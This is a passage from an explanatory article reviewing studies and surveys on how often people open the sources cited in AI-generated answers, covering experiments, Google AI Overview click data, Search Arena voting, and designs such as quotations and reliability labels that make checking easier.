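| Confidence in own answer when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Opened a link when the AI was right | – | – | 28% | 25% |
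| Opened a link when the AI was wrong | – | – | 28% | 22% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, but the 6-point rise by itself was not. When the reply had an explanation, adding links changed acceptance by only 2 points for right answers and 6 for wrong ones.

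Links alone gave the best overall accuracy here, but that depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is right with probability $q$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be 63% with the answer alone, 69% with links, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Links would still help, but adding them to an explanation would raise accuracy by only about 2 points.

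An explanation can also expose a mistake without the reader opening any links. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

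### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one link on each of the four questions that had links, and they account for more than half of the cases in which a participant opened any link on a question.

People were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong than when it was right. When Theta's answer was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link ended up right, compared with 24% of those who ignored the links and 20% of those who had none. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

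Even after opening a link, 63% gave the wrong answer. Perhaps they read too little of the page, or the page didn't settle the question. The linked pages may also have seemed to favour the wrong answer, because Kim and colleagues found them by asking the AI search engine Perplexity why that answer was correct.

### Good links and willing readers

The links were still better than many that readers see. They all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Audits of AI search tools and research reports, by contrast, have found many citations that don't support their claims. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. That strategy fails if a linked page contains the same mistake or doesn't cover the question.

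An irrelevant link can also lead a reader who opens it to reject a right answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports that people who opened a source accepted the answer 58% of the time if the page matched it and 16% if the page was unrelated. Half the answers were right in each case, so many of the rejections after seeing an unrelated page must have been mistakes. People opened sources for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others, which suggests that a hedge can prompt checking. This was a pilot study with six participants, so its figures are very uncertain.

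Taking part in a study probably also increases clicking. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. The participants checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where ChatGPT supplied them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched may explain some of the difference, but many participants had asked ChatGPT for sources, so they were also more likely to want to see them.

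The rest of the display matters too: in the medical experiment, people who saw a diagram of step scores opened links less often.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Outside the laboratory, people often read AI answers without setting out to use an AI system. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of American adults reported reading the AI summaries at the top of search results.

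The best-known data on what they do next comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in 2025. It covers 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. These were their next actions:

| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
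|---|---|---|
| Opened a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't in the results. The researchers counted a click on the summary if the next page someone visited was one of the first three the summary cited. They considered a session over if the person left the browser for at least five seconds.

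The 1% is probably a little too low. The researchers didn't count clicks on a fourth or later source, and they had to repeat the searches in April to see the summaries, which may have changed since March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, adds that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". But the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach the rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

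Pew's comparison can't show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches. Chapekis and colleagues found that the difference in clicking remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

A later randomised experiment, reported in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), provides stronger evidence. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results for one group, moving the other results up to fill the gap, and left the page unchanged for another. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them dropped out.

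On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, excluding advertisements, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. People made no such click on 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. Overviews had a measurable effect only when they were at the top of the page. In an article for ProMarket with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

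These figures show that people read the overview instead of pages they would otherwise have visited. They include clicks on ordinary results, so they don't show how many people opened an overview's sources. Over the two weeks, people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google, and hardly any noticed a change.

### Where people click more

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 *Washington Post* readers in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer with links to up to five *Post* articles above the usual search results. Compared with ordinary search, about 14 more searches in every 100 led to one of the cited articles, and 21 fewer led to an ordinary result. These readers opened fewer articles per search but searched more often, so they opened about 6% more articles each.

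Readers' purposes probably explain much of the contrast with Google's 1%. People who search a newspaper's archive usually want an article to read, while someone who asks Google for a date may need nothing more than the answer. The *Post* experiment therefore shows that readers will use links in AI answers, but not that they use them to check those answers. Lee and colleagues note that people may click for more detail as well as to verify a claim.

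Roughly four in ten people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. This estimate comes from a survey for Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), in which 9% of respondents in 27 markets used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they did this. Self-reports are much less reliable than browsing records, and these users are unusually interested in news.

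Among chatbot users who click through, 51% do so for more detail. According to The Decoder's report on the survey, 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. Verifying facts and checking the source were both more common reasons among chatbot users than among people who click through from search engines or social media.

### Links that persuade without being opened

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Wrong answers without an explanation averaged 2.8, and adding three links raised this to 3.9. The text was otherwise the same, and participants opened no links in 72% of cases, so much of the increase probably came from just seeing the links. Participants also became more confident in their own answers, from 4.9 to 5.4, although only 32% of those answers were right. One participant wrote that when Theta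 supplied sources, "I felt the answers were more credible".

Votes on real chatbot answers follow a similar pattern. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people who had asked their own questions and chosen between answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search. The researchers estimated how each feature of an answer related to the votes, using a model that in simplified form is

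$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + \beta d)}}$$

Here $s$ is the difference in overall strength between the two systems, $d$ is answer A's advantage on the feature, on a standardised scale, and $\beta$ is the feature's weight. A weight of 0 would mean no relationship.

People tended to prefer answers with more citations (weight 0.209). For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The weight was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations corresponds to winning 57.1% of votes, and the same advantage in irrelevant citations to 56.8%.

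Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that people liked, such as covering more ground. Still, voters who had opened the irrelevant pages would presumably have been less likely to vote for the answer, so the near-equal weights suggest that many didn't open them.

Voters seemed to respond to which sites an answer cited. They tended to prefer answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject those citing Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about current events. A developer who trains a model on such votes has an incentive to add more links, whether or not they support the text.

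### Whether a few careful readers are enough

A link can be useful even if hardly anyone opens it. Few people follow the footnotes in a history book, but the author knows that a critic who does can expose an invented source. On this view, the 1% of readers who click links also protect the readers who don't.

The argument works best when many people read the same text. If each reader has a 1% chance of checking a claim, the chance that at least one of $N$ readers does so is

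$$1 - 0.99^N$$

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of checking a source, the chance that at least one does is more than 99% for a newspaper article with 500 readers, but only 1% for a chatbot's answer to one person. Even when that person finds a mistake, the next person to ask may get the same mistake in different words. A Google overview for a popular search is closer to the newspaper article, although its text and sources can change from day to day.

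Some evidence suggests that a minority of readers check sources. Forty-five of Kim and colleagues' participants opened links at every opportunity, and many chatbot users who click through say they do so to verify facts. Links also let researchers check on behalf of everyone else. The audits of AI Overviews and research reports could measure how often the cited pages support the claims only because those products supplied links.

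For links to make companies accountable, someone who finds a mistake also has to report it, and the company has to correct the system that made it. None of these studies tests whether links lead companies to make such corrections. The Search Arena votes suggest that companies have less reason to do so, since people comparing answers seem to penalize unsupported citations only slightly.

Less traffic could also harm the pages that readers would use to check generated text. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the feature has reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Wikipedia depends on some of its visitors to correct mistakes.

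### Making a check take seconds

Opening links takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. If 2% of an answer's claims are wrong and each check takes a minute, a reader will spend about 50 minutes for each mistake found, even if they miss none. If a check takes ten seconds, the figure falls to about eight minutes. Few readers would spend 50 minutes this way, so ignoring the links can be sensible.

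Showing the source's words beside the claim removes the slowest steps in checking it, which are loading the page and finding the right passage. GopherCite displayed a quotation with every answer, and Anthropic's Citations feature gives developers the exact sentences to display. However, a quotation can mislead if it is too short. For example, a page might say that Mary Anning is often credited with finding the ichthyosaur's skull, and in the next sentence that her brother found it. Quoting only the first sentence would seem to confirm the mistaken claim that Anning found it.

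A link can also connect a phrase to the passage it is based on. The writing assistant for climate stories used links like this, but people did not clearly open more documents. The experiment with highlighted facts from the question showed that faster checking isn't always better, so designers need to measure whether people catch mistakes as well as how quickly they work.

Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler change, highlighting sources or placing them above the explanation so that they are harder to miss. Position matters because many people read only the beginning. In a usability study reported in Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, the typical reader scrolled through only the first 30% of an overview.

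Reliability labels help readers judge whether to believe a cited page. NewsGuard (2026), a company whose journalists rate news sites, announced in May 2026 that its browser extension now shows a score out of 100 beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. The Russian state news agency TASS scores 15 and carries a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month, so it mostly reaches people who already care about the quality of their sources.

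The announcement gives no evidence on whether the labels change what readers believe. The labels could correct some of the preferences in the Search Arena votes, since a reader would see at a glance that a source has a poor record. But NewsGuard's extension covers about 13,000 sites, mainly news and information publishers, so a souvenir shop's page on the Eiffel Tower would probably have no score. NewsGuard also rates whole sites, so a high score can appear beside a page that doesn't contain the claim.
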